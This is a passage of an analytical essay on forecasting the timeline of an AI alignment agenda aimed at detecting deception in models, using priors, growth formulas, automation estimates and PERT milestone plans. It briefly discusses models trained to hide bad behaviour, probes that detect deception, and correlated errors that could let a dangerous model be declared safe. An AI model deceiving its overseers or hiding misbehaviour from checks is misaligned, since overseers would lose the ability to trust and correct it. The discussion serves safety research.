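In the most common case, people can see that they are not close to a solution. Nobody expects spending another $100 on fusion to solve it today, yet both priors assign some chance of success to every extra unit of effort. Cotton-Barratt argues that this matters little when deciding whether to fund a problem, because the counterfactual effect of extra money depends mostly on later stages. It matters more when estimating a date. If Agenda A's researchers are sure that the next 1,600 researcher-years won't be enough, the cut-off moves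 from 1,400 to 3,000 researcher-years, and the chance of success by 2036 drops from 30% to 21%.

### What failed approaches reveal

The threshold model uses only total effort, so it treats ten years spent on one bad idea the same as ten years spread over ten ideas. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes the two. In its model, a solver spends resources to think up approaches and divides effort among them. The problem is either easy or hard, and each approach has a probability $\nu$ of being valid. Effort can succeed only on a valid approach, at a rate $\lambda$ that is higher if the problem is easy. The solver therefore can't tell whether a failure is due to a flawed approach or a hard problem.

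If $K$ units of effort on one approach have failed, the chance of that happening was $S(K) = 1-\nu+\nu e^{-\lambda K}$, with one value for hard problems, $S_H$, and another for easy ones, $S_E$. If the solver began with a probability $\delta$ that the problem is hard and has now spent $K$ on each of $N$ approaches, Bayes' rule changes that probability to

$$\frac{\delta\, S_H(K)^N}{\delta\, S_H(K)^N+(1-\delta)\,S_E(K)^N}.$$

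One of Wu's numerical examples has $\nu = 0.75$, a 50% prior probability that the problem is hard, and success rates of 1 if it is hard and 2 if it is easy. With two approaches, the probability that the problem is hard rises to 69% after one unit of failed effort on each. It then falls to 57% after three units on each and 51% after five, because by then both approaches are almost certainly flawed, and effort on a flawed approach provides no information about difficulty. Spreading the same ten units over ten approaches, one unit to each, would have raised the probability to 98%.

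So a forecaster should ask how Agenda A's 1,400 researcher-years were divided. If most of them went into two approaches that have clearly failed, they are weak evidence about how a third would do. If they were spread across many different ideas, they are much stronger evidence that the problem is hard. The effect on the forecast depends on how much slower progress is on hard problems. In the example it is only half as fast, so the forecasts differ by just eight points. One unit of effort on a fresh approach has a 56% chance of success after the two-approach history and a 48% chance after the ten-approach one.

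Wu also finds that if the difficulty is known, the solver should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, failure on a second approach makes the first look better, because the problem may just take longer to solve. In the example, the solver works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time, then the second for just as long, then returns to both before trying anything new. The amount of time each approach gets before the solver moves on keeps rising. Returning to a dropped idea therefore doesn't necessarily mean an agenda is in trouble.

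### Do real fields show logarithmic returns?

A log-uniform prior describes one forecaster's ignorance of one problem. Cotton-Barratt also argued that whole fields behave similarly in hindsight, so there is some chance of checking the idea against history. Suppose a field contains many problems whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, with benefits that are unrelated to difficulty and not dominated by one huge discovery. About as many problems will take 10 to 100 units of work as 100 to 1,000, but the second group will take ten times as much work in total. Cotton-Barratt shows that each doubling of total resources therefore brings roughly the same benefit, whether researchers choose problems perfectly or start with the easiest.

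Returns fall off somewhat more slowly if researchers work on all the problems at once. In a simulation of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, the value of an extra unit of effort fell by a factor of 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it.

The logarithmic law implies that a field whose resources grow exponentially will progress at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a roughly constant rate while resources grew exponentially. Drug approvals in the United States followed the same pattern, though possibly for other reasons. Cotton-Barratt also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in young ones, where output rises faster with effort. The study counted leading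 contributors, which is an uncertain measure of progress. AI alignment is a young field, so the logarithmic law may underestimate its progress.

For Agenda A, steady growth in effort turns the 30% into about three percentage points for every year up to 2036.

### Tractability and point estimates

If returns are logarithmic, problems differ less in tractability than people tend to assume. Tractability here means the chance that doubling the effort spent so far will solve the problem, with an assumed typical value of 10%. The next doubling would be certain to solve a problem ten times as tractable, and such problems are rare. A problem a tenth as tractable would have a 1% chance, which under a log-uniform prior requires an upper bound about $10^{30}$ times the effort already spent. Hardly anyone would set the bound that high for a problem they think is possible to solve. Most problems worth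 discussing should therefore lie within a factor of 100 of one another, and a claim that alignment is 1,000 times less tractable than malaria control needs a special reason.

One such reason is that the problem may be impossible or, like teleportation, offer no line of attack. Another is that its cost may be known. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not have vaccinated the world. The argument is also partly circular, because it assumes logarithmic returns and its conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. A school student who has spent 100 hours on a research-level problem and tried every method they know may well have less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100.

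Similar tractability doesn't mean that a little more effort is likely to determine whether an agenda succeeds. People who campaign for more work on a problem often talk as if it did, arguing that the world will fall just short without a small increase in effort. This argument treats difficulty as a single number. Suppose a funder thinks Agenda A needs 10,000 researcher-years and expects it to get 9,900 by 2036. Paying for another 100 then looks certain to make the difference. But under the log-uniform prior with an upper bound of one million, those 100 researcher-years raise the chance of success by 0.15 percentage points. The grant may still be worth the money if success is valuable enough, but it probably won't be decisive.

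### Published views on the difficulty of alignment

Alignment researchers seldom state their uncertainty in researcher-years. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are largely sufficient. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable and nobody should deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios, so they can't be turned into a forecast. It also warns that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. If so, early progress would be weak evidence that $D$ is small.

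Chris Olah, an Anthropic researcher, drew a finer scale of difficulty with five marks: trivial, steam engine, Apollo programme, P versus NP, and impossible. His curve for Anthropic's view peaks between the steam engine and Apollo, with a second peak near impossible. A single log-uniform distribution fits this curve poorly, but one combined with a separate probability that the problem is impossible fits it fairly well.

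Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the evidence so far has not ruled out Apollo-level difficulty. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP but thinks it could be close. He accepts that if the remaining task is only to remove bad behaviour that developers can detect, alignment is in the trivial or steam-engine range. He worries that researchers have so far met only the easy version, in which anyone can check whether a model is misaligned. A commenter replying to Hubinger doubts that checking will get much harder, because the bad characters that models learn from human writing are at a human level. The commenter also notes that probes did very well at detecting deception in models trained to hide bad behaviour, but Smith and colleagues questioned this kind of evidence because a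 planted behaviour may not involve any intention to deceive.

Roger Dearnaley tried to put numbers on Olah's scale in *How hard a problem is alignment* (2026). He used language models to make rough estimates of the effort behind each comparison:

| Problem | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | about 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
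| P versus NP, in total | 6,000–60,000 |
| AI alignment and safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

Dearnaley then compared alignment with the other fields at the same level of effort. Steam engineers had spent 3,600 person-years by about 1870, when they had safety valves and most of thermodynamics. Rocket engineers had spent 10,000 by about 1950, when few people expected a Moon landing within decades. He judges alignment to be less advanced than steam safety was but more advanced than rocketry was, so its difficulty probably lies between them. His gut feeling is that about 10% of the work is done, or perhaps 20% if the more routine part is excluded.

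These figures are very uncertain. ChatGPT and Claude gave estimates of past alignment work that barely overlapped, and one reader objected that a person-year now achieves far more than it did in the nineteenth century. With his middle figure of 10,000 person-years so far, "10% done" implies a difficulty of 100,000 person-years. He expects total effort to grow to about two and a half times its current level in five years. The work would then be 25% done, and if the difficulty were exactly 100,000, there would be no chance of finishing within those five years. A log-uniform prior from 10,000 to his Apollo figure gives a 16% chance over the same period, before allowing for the possibility that the problem can't be solved.

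We can also use his comparisons to set an upper bound on how much work Agenda A might need. Its chance of success by 2036 is 25% if the upper bound is the work Apollo took, and 64% if it is the work steam engine safety took.

The row for P versus NP shows the limits of measuring difficulty by the amount of work required. By these estimates it needs far less work than Apollo, yet Olah places it further along the scale. Dearnaley argues that beyond Apollo the scale measures dependence on a new idea rather than quantity of work, and a government can't get a new idea by hiring hundreds of thousands of people. He doubts that alignment depends on a new idea in this way, though he can't rule it out. If it does, most of the researcher-years in any forecast are the wrong kind, and a prior over their total number is little help in predicting when success will come.

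## Turning required effort into calendar years

A difficulty prior is in researcher-years, but a funder needs a date. To convert researcher-years into a date, the forecaster must estimate how many people will work on the agenda in each future year.

An agenda that needs $E$ more researcher-years takes $E/L$ years if the number of people working on it stays at $L$. Suppose Agenda A needs 10,000 researcher-years in all, of which 8,600 remain. Its 300 researchers would take about 29 years to finish.

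If the number of people grows at a continuous rate $g$, there will be $Le^{gt}$ of them after $t$ years. The work they do in $T$ years is

$$E=\int_0^T Le^{gt}\,dt=\frac{L}{g}\left(e^{gT}-1\right),$$

and solving for $T$ gives

$$T=\frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1+\frac{gE}{L}\right).$$

Agenda A grows by 20% a year, so $g$ is the natural logarithm of 1.2, or 0.182, and the 8,600 researcher-years take ten years. Half of the work happens in the last three years, when far more people are doing it. The formula can also check the inputs. A field that reached 300 people by growing 20% a year for ten years has accumulated about 1,380 researcher-years, close to Agenda A's 1,400.

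Growth makes the date much less sensitive to errors in $E$. Ten times as much work would take 287 years at constant size but 22 years with 20% growth. Growth also reduces the benefit of a one-off hiring round. Doubling Agenda A's staff overnight would cut the time from ten years to seven, whereas without growth it would cut the time in half.

Applying the formula to a whole difficulty prior gives a distribution over dates. Under the log-uniform prior with an upper bound of one million researcher-years, the middle half of the distribution for further effort runs from 5,800 to 192,000 researcher-years. That 33-fold range in effort becomes a roughly threefold range in calendar time, from 8 to 26 years, with a median of 17.

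The late end of the range deserves some scepticism, because Agenda A would employ 35,000 people by then. If it stopped growing at 3,000 people, the median would move only from 17 years to 20, but the late end would move from 26 years to 72. When growth stops therefore matters little for a forecast that covers only the next decade.

### How fast the field is growing

Stephen McAleese has twice counted the people who work on AI safety. In 2022 he found about 400, 300 of them in technical research, and his model had the technical group growing by 28% a year. His 2025 figures, given in a comment under *what happened to the only 400 people work in ai safety*, are 600 technical staff and 500 others, mostly in policy and advocacy. When he fitted a new curve to the technical staff numbers since 2010, he got growth of 21% a year, while his two headcounts alone imply 26%. At any of these rates, Agenda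 A's 8,600 researcher-years of work would take eight and a half to ten years.

McAleese counted staff at organisations that work on AI safety. Readers objected that this misses many academics and Chinese groups, and includes some staff who spend their time on other things. The share of researchers it misses seems to be rising, which would make the count understate the field's growth rate. Safety papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 101 in 2023 to 744 in 2025, according to a count in which a language model sorted every accepted paper by its title and abstract. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with only 150 of 954 in 2026.

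Papers are a poor measure of researcher-years because someone can write one safety paper and go back to other work. Still, most of the recent growth seems to come from people McAleese's method would miss, so 21% may be too low for the field as a whole.

A single agenda can also grow at a very different rate from its field. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference count, only 34 were mainly about scheming and deception, the topic closest to Agenda A. For a real agenda, the forecaster should count the names on its papers and its job listings each year, and fit the growth rate to those counts.

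### When extra people help less

The formula assumes that 600 people get twice as much done as 300. In practice they get less than that done, because they duplicate more of each other's experiments, spend more time in meetings and wait longer for the same computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Jones's standard model of research, which allows for this. In it, the rate of progress is proportional to $L^{\lambda}$, where $L$ is headcount. Doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress if $\lambda$ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

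Suppose we measure the remaining work in researcher-years at today's team size. The time needed becomes

$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda g}\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda gE}{L}\right).$$

Agenda A's ten years become 12 if $\lambda$ is 0.75, 14 if it is 0.5 and 18 if it is 0.25. Even severe crowding therefore adds less time than a complete end to growth, which would stretch the ten years to 29.

Nobody knows the right value of $\lambda$ for alignment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy way to estimate it: ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers and the same computing power, with the same researchers and twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both. An answer of "40% more" to the first question implies a $\lambda$ of about 0.49. If doubling both would give much more progress than doubling researchers alone, the agenda is short of computing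 power as well as people, and a forecast that counts only researcher-years will be too optimistic unless the computing budget grows too.

Dearnaley's figure for Apollo already includes the duplication and waiting that went on in a very large programme. Taking an upper bound from that figure and then applying a low $\lambda$ to Agenda A's growth would count the loss from crowding twice.

### Serial work

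Extra people don't shorten serial work. Nate Soares, of MIRI, illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them.

With 300 people, the simple formula gives 1,000/300, or a little over three years. The toy model gives 25 years, because the four long pieces can run at the same time but none can go faster. Soares used the model to criticise safety researchers who also advance AI capabilities. If AGI is 26 years away, work that finishes all 900 parallel years but brings AGI two years closer leaves only 24 years for the serial pieces, which need 25.

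His examples of serial work are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, each of which took one person years of concentrated thought. He also argues that a field sometimes has to train a new generation in a flawed framework before anyone can move beyond it. If alignment needs three such generations, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it. His example at the other extreme is watching how current models behave, which thousands of people can do at once.

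Soares makes a related claim, that alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack if four people capable of leading research, all working in the same direction, finish in about a quarter of the time one would take. He says he has tried several ways of getting researchers to stack and failed. In the notation above, he thinks $\lambda$ is close to zero for this kind of work.

One critic replied that this outcome was predictable, because a million people can't build a nuclear power station a thousand times faster than a thousand people can. Good researchers are often inexperienced managers, the critic added, so we can learn little from a few failed attempts to coordinate them. Nathan Helm-Burger, who has worked in academia, put the odds that two competent researchers see a new problem the same way and also work well together at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000. At those odds, finding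 no match among ten recruits is unsurprising. He suggests setting up hundreds of small teams and expecting perhaps 1% of them to succeed.

Adding independent teams would shorten even serial work somewhat. Suppose one team takes between 15 and 35 years to finish a serial piece of work, with every length equally likely. A single team would take 25 years on average, while the fastest of ten would take just under 17. The fastest of a hundred would finish only slightly sooner, since no team can take less than 15 years.

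Another commenter pointed out that all of Soares's examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, whereas engineering often speeds up dramatically in wartime when governments add people. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem. Others think rough, practical know-how about alignment may be good enough for AI at about the human level, which could then help develop the theory for stronger systems. Much of this disagreement is about what has to succeed, because a complete theory of minds probably requires long stretches of work that has to be done in sequence, while a detector that passes a test may not.

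Agenda A has a criterion of the second kind, but some of its work looks conceptual. For example, answering Smith and colleagues' objections about labelling may require working out what belief means for a model. Suppose a small group could do that in six years while everyone else does the remaining work. If the remaining work takes ten years, the conceptual step doesn't change the estimate. It would lengthen the estimate only if the remaining work took less than six years.

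### Adding AI

AI could have that effect. Agenda A's baseline conditions exclude any speed-up from AI, but many forecasters would want to drop that condition. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole runs

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times faster, a relation computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 80% of the work runs ten times faster, the whole runs 3.6 times faster. The 8,600 researcher-years shrink to about 2,400, and ten years become five.

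The time falls by only half because the cut removes the last years of the schedule, when the team would have been largest. Even faster AI would save little more time. If AI did its 80% instantly, the work as a whole would go five times faster and take four years. If the tenfold speed-up came only after three years of ordinary work, the total would be six years.

In all of these cases except the last, the six-year conceptual step now determines the completion date. If the rest of the work has to wait for that step, the total is 11 years, longer than the original estimate without AI.

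| Assumptions for Agenda A | Time to do 8,600 researcher-years of work | Chance of success by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 29 years | 17% |
| 20% growth | 10 years | 30% |
| 28% growth | 8.5 years | 36% |
| 20% growth, $\lambda$ = 0.5 | 14 years | 23% |
| 20% growth, 80% of the work ten times faster | 5 years | 48% |
| 20% growth, $\lambda$ = 0.5, 80% of the work ten times faster | 6 years | 40% |

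The last column uses the log-uniform prior with an upper bound of one million researcher-years and omits the serial step. Even a 3.6-fold speed-up for the whole decade raises the chance of success only from 30% to 48%, because the work may require far more than 8,600 researcher-years.

The 3.6 figure also depends on people moving freely from the automated work to the rest. Suppose instead that the remaining fifth of the work is choosing research questions, and only a fifth of the staff are any good at it. Those people would be busy for ten years with or without automation, so the agenda would take less labor but finish no sooner.

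### What automated researchers have done so far

The best result for automated alignment research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score on three to five safety benchmarks. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' findings.

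On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result also doesn't give a value for $s$, because the agents took most of a working day too. The difference in price is clearer, at about \$4 an hour in model fees for an agent and \$150 an hour for a person.

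Agents given a human idea to start from did no better than agents left to choose their own direction. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) suggests that this doesn't hold generally, so it may not always be possible to automate the choice of research direction. In its experiments on creating benchmarks, humans still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas, whereas Chen and colleagues' agents started with benchmarks that people had already chosen and validated. For Agenda A, building a trustworthy set of honest and deceptive transcripts is a large part of the problem.

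In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that has no ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. An agent had six days, \$3,000 of model credit and computing time for each question, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded what it wrote.

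The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, from literature reviews to debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their research judgment was much worse. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and when AI reviewers found basic flaws, they added caveats instead of changing their approach. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget.

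Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own approach. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The comparison with Chen and colleagues is still informative because the main runs in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, which did research well when a benchmark scored every attempt and poorly when it had to judge the quality of its own work.

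The experiment also showed how hard it is to guess $p$. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve. They were wrong, even though engineering is the easiest part of research to observe.

Harder alignment failures will probably slow the agents down even where a benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues point out that some of these failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. One machine can run a half-hour test 336 times a week, but a three-day test only twice. An agent can't shorten a test by thinking faster, though more machines can run tests in parallel.

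### Mistakes that nobody catches

A benchmark score can also improve while the underlying problem remains. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how far a result on today's models carries over to a much more capable one. If developers train agents to win human approval, the remaining errors will mostly be the ones people are least likely to notice.

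Errors made by copies of the same model also tend to be correlated. Suppose five studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is about 0.03% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they all rely on the same assumption and are wrong only when it is. A developer who treats the studies as independent could declare a dangerous model safe, and Bowkis and colleagues stress that this can happen even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research.

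This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and shared assumptions are a problem in human research too. It matters for forecasting because automation could bring forward the date when an agenda appears to succeed by much more than the date when it actually succeeds. Agenda A is partly protected because an outside group does the testing, but less so if that group relies on similar AI systems to label its transcripts. It is safer to assume that human checking will remain in the slow part of the work.

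### Dividing the work by type

A forecaster can improve the estimate by choosing a separate value of $p$ for each kind of work. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) sorts alignment research into four kinds. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over nearly all of the first kind, carrying out well-specified experiments and proofs, within 6 to 12 months. He expected open-ended technical work to take longer. He expected AI to help with turning vague worries into precise questions by a factor of about two, with no step change within 18 months. Strategic judgment about which directions matter would probably be automated last.

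He also estimated that AI would automate well-scoped theory 6 to 12 months later than empirical machine learning. At the time, the best models solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and a similar share of tasks on a difficult coding benchmark. From this indirect evidence, he judged scoped theory to be about as hard for AI as open-ended engineering. The hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October make any lag look smaller for theorems that someone has already stated. They are much weaker evidence about how well AI can find the right thing to prove, which Africa considers the main bottleneck.

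Africa was also one of the two graders in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, so his view of what AI can't do isn't fully independent of the low score for the personas paper.

To apply his scheme to Agenda A, suppose that 60% of the remaining work is technical and runs ten times faster, 20% is the framing of precise questions and runs twice as fast, and 20% is strategic judgment and doesn't speed up. These shares are invented. The work left for people is then

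$$\frac{0.6}{10}+\frac{0.2}{2}+0.2=0.36$$

of the original amount, so the whole runs 2.8 times faster and takes just under six years. Five-sixths of what people still have to do is framing questions and exercising judgment. The growth rate in the formula should then be the growth in people who can do those things, and McAleese's headcounts don't separate them from everyone else.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

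So far $s$ has been a constant, but better AI may help to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when that loop would keep accelerating with no further growth in human labour or computing power. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and go round the loop in three steps:

1. A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, judging by past growth rates.
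2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to the index.
3. Each point on the index raises research productivity by some percentage, which nobody has measured well.

For the loop to return more than the 1% it started with, each point must raise productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey by the research organisation METR found that technical workers were 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over the same 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues add that the true figure is probably rising, so it could still reach 15%.

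Their calculation covers research on AI capabilities. Alignment researchers don't need the loop to sustain itself, because they benefit from better models even if those come entirely from bigger computers and more staff. If such models doubled the productivity of Agenda A's researchers every two years, $g$ would rise from 0.182 to 0.529, and the 8,600 researcher-years would take a little over five years. The six-year conceptual step would still determine the finish date, unless the models sped that up too.

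## Breaking the agenda into milestones

The six-year conceptual step in the last section was a guess about one piece of Agenda A. A milestone plan makes a similar guess about every piece, so it needs someone who knows the work well. In return, it shows which pieces are likely to hold up the rest. The procedure is:

1. Start from the success criterion and ask what must exist just before anyone could meet it. Repeat the question for each answer until the list reaches work that people can start today.
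2. Write down, for each milestone, the test that would show someone had reached it.
3. Mark which milestones have to wait for which others.
4. Give each milestone a low, a likely and a high duration, counted from when its prerequisites are ready.
5. Give each one a reaching probability, which is the chance that anyone ever reaches it, assuming the prerequisites are in place.

Working backwards guards against listing whatever the team already plans to do next and assuming that it leads to the goal.

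Agenda A needs transcripts that independent experts agree are honest or deceptive, a detector that meets the required error rates on them, and a successful outside test on models its builders haven't seen. Suppose its researchers give these figures, in years:

| Milestone | Low | Likely | High | Mean | Standard deviation | Reaching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed transcripts | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.7 |
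| Working detector | 1 | 3 | 11 | 4.0 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| Outside test | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

### Adding up the durations

The means and standard deviations come from PERT, which the US Navy developed in 1958 for Polaris, a ballistic missile launched from submarines. The programme involved thousands of contractors, many of them building things nobody had built before, so a single duration for each task would have meant little. PERT's designers asked engineers for an optimistic duration $a$, a most likely one $m$ and a pessimistic one $b$, and used

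$$\text{mean}=\frac{a+4m+b}{6},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\frac{b-a}{6}.$$

The Polaris missile was ready ahead of schedule, which made PERT famous. Harvey Sapolsky, who wrote a history of the programme, concluded that PERT had done more to impress outsiders than to manage the work, so Polaris's success is weak evidence for the method.

Agenda A's milestones follow one another, so their means add up to 8.0 years. If the durations are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) also add, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0 years for the total. A deadline at the end of 2036 allows ten years, which is one standard deviation above the mean. PERT treats the total as roughly normal, so the chance of meeting that deadline is 84% if every milestone is reachable.

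The milestones' likely durations add up to six years. The chance of succeeding within six years is only 16%, because each milestone can overrun by far more than it can finish early.

Reachability makes a much bigger difference. The chance of reaching all three milestones is $0.7\times0.5\times0.8$, or 28%, which cuts the 84% to 24%. There is also no median date, because under this plan the agenda has a 72% chance of never succeeding.

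PERT's standard deviation assumes that $a$ and $b$ are close to the extremes. But people asked for a low and a high figure often give a range they expect to miss one time in ten. If Agenda A's low and high figures are 5th and 95th percentiles, each range covers about 3.3 standard deviations instead of six. With the same mean, and assuming every milestone is reachable, the chance of finishing within ten years falls from 84% to 71%.

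### The critical path and simulation

In many agendas, people can work on some milestones at the same time. The total time then depends on the critical path, which is the chain of dependent milestones that takes the longest. To find it, the forecaster schedules each milestone to start when its last prerequisite is ready and follows the dates through to the end. Shortening a milestone that isn't on the critical path doesn't make the agenda finish sooner.

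Every milestone in Agenda A is on the critical path. If people could build the detector without waiting for the agreed transcripts, the critical path would be only the detector and the outside test, and its mean duration would be 5.5 years. Finding a way to remove that dependency could help a research manager more than hiring would.

Forecasters now usually simulate the plan instead of adding up the milestones' average durations. Each run randomly draws whether each milestone is reachable and how long it takes, then calculates the finishing date. The share of 10,000 runs that finish by 2036 is the estimated probability of success by then. The random error in that estimate is about half a percentage point, far less than the error in the inputs. The runs also show how often each milestone was on the longest path.

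For Agenda A's simple chain, simulation gives about the same answer as PERT. Simulation is more useful when delays spread from one part of a project to another. *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, by Reeves, Kayat and Lim, describes a probabilistic method for the equipment NASA then planned to use on the Moon. They recommend a distribution for every uncertain input, based on past projects where possible. Nobody has built a permanent lunar habitat, so they suggest looking at research habitats in the Arctic and under the sea.

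### Why the date comes out too early

Plain PERT considers only one path of work. Suppose a milestone needs two independent branches of work, each with a 50% chance of being done in three years. The chance that both are done by then is only 25%, so an estimate based on one branch is too optimistic. Planners call this merge bias. NASA's plans had the same structure, because a delay to either the Orion crew vehicle or the Ares I rocket could have held up the other.

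Suppose Agenda A also needs software that can read the internals of any developer's models, which takes as long as the agreed transcripts and the detector together. The outside test can't start until both branches finish, so the true mean is about nine years, and the chance of finishing within ten years falls from 84% to 72%. PERT still gives 8.0 years because the two branches have the same mean.

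Durations also tend to be correlated. A shortage of computing power would slow all of Agenda A's milestones, and Reeves and colleagues point out that managers may take money from other projects to rescue a late one. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of durations, the chance of finishing within ten years is 78%, and with perfect correlation it is 74%. Perfect correlation also raises the chance of finishing within five years from 6% to 17%, because if one milestone takes less time than expected, they all do.

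Research also loops back to earlier steps, whereas a PERT network only runs forwards. In its 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, the British research funder ARIA warned software teams that some requirements would become clear only as the project went on, and it wanted them to move quickly between design, testing and redesign. In the thesis that launched the programme, also called *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) expected the programme's theory researchers not to get too attached to their first projects and perhaps to change course every quarter or even every month.

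If each outside test of Agenda A's detector has a 30% chance of sending its builders back to design a new one, and repeated work takes as long as it did the first time, the mean rises to 10.4 years. The chance of finishing within ten years falls to 61%.

The list may also leave out milestones that nobody has thought of. A plan for Agenda A written in 2017 could easily have omitted the agreed transcripts, since Smith and colleagues set out their objections about labelling only in 2025. One more milestone like that would raise the mean to 10.5 years and lower the chance of finishing within ten years to 41%, before counting the risk that nobody reaches it. A forecaster can estimate how often this happens by counting the steps that old plans from the same field left out.

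### Why multiplying steps can give too low an answer

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. Trump won the nomination, which doesn't by itself prove that 2% was wrong. But the method is clearly flawed, because a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought at the start, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be higher.

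The same is true of research. If experts agree on a large set of deceptive transcripts, they have probably learned what deception looks like inside a model, which would help them build the detector. The 0.5 for the detector should be the probability of building it given that the transcripts exist. If you estimate it assuming today's confusion about labelling, you will count that difficulty twice.

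Long lists make such errors worse. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten steps to get a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, an average of 58% per step. If the average were 80%, the result would be 11%. Few people can tell a 58% chance from an 80% chance on an unfamiliar question, so a long product can be wrong by a factor of 27 even when each estimate looks reasonable.

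Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that every step is necessary. Suppose the 0.5 probability for Agenda A's detector covers only probes, and researchers have two other approaches, each with a 30% chance of working. If the three approaches are independent, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.5\times0.7\times0.7$, or about 76%. The real figure is probably lower because, as in Wu's model, a hard problem makes every approach less likely to succeed.

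Dalrymple built alternatives into Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to use advanced AI inside systems with mathematical safety guarantees. He wasn't sure that AI could find full proofs of safety, so the programme also explored a weaker kind of certificate based on randomised calculations. He planned three demonstrations. He thought the programme would be valuable if any one of them worked, but that all three were needed to show a viable path to safe transformative AI. If each had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 88%, and the chance that all three would work would be 13%. A forecaster therefore has to know whether success means at least one demonstration working or all three.

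The table changes one thing at a time in Agenda A's plan and includes the reaching probabilities.

| Change to the plan | Chance of success by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
| A second branch, certain to finish but as long as the first two milestones | 20% |
| Perfectly correlated durations | 21% |
| A 30% chance that each outside test sends the detector back | 17% |
| One omitted milestone like the agreed transcripts | 8% |
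| Two more independent approaches to the detector | 36% |

Omitting a necessary milestone distorts an estimate most, because the missing step adds both a delay and another way to fail. But plans usually err in the other direction too, since people who overlook a necessary step can also overlook a way around one. Correcting only for forgotten steps would therefore make the estimated probability of success too low. One remedy is to estimate the probability of succeeding by a route not on the list and add it to the total.

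### What alignment organisations have published

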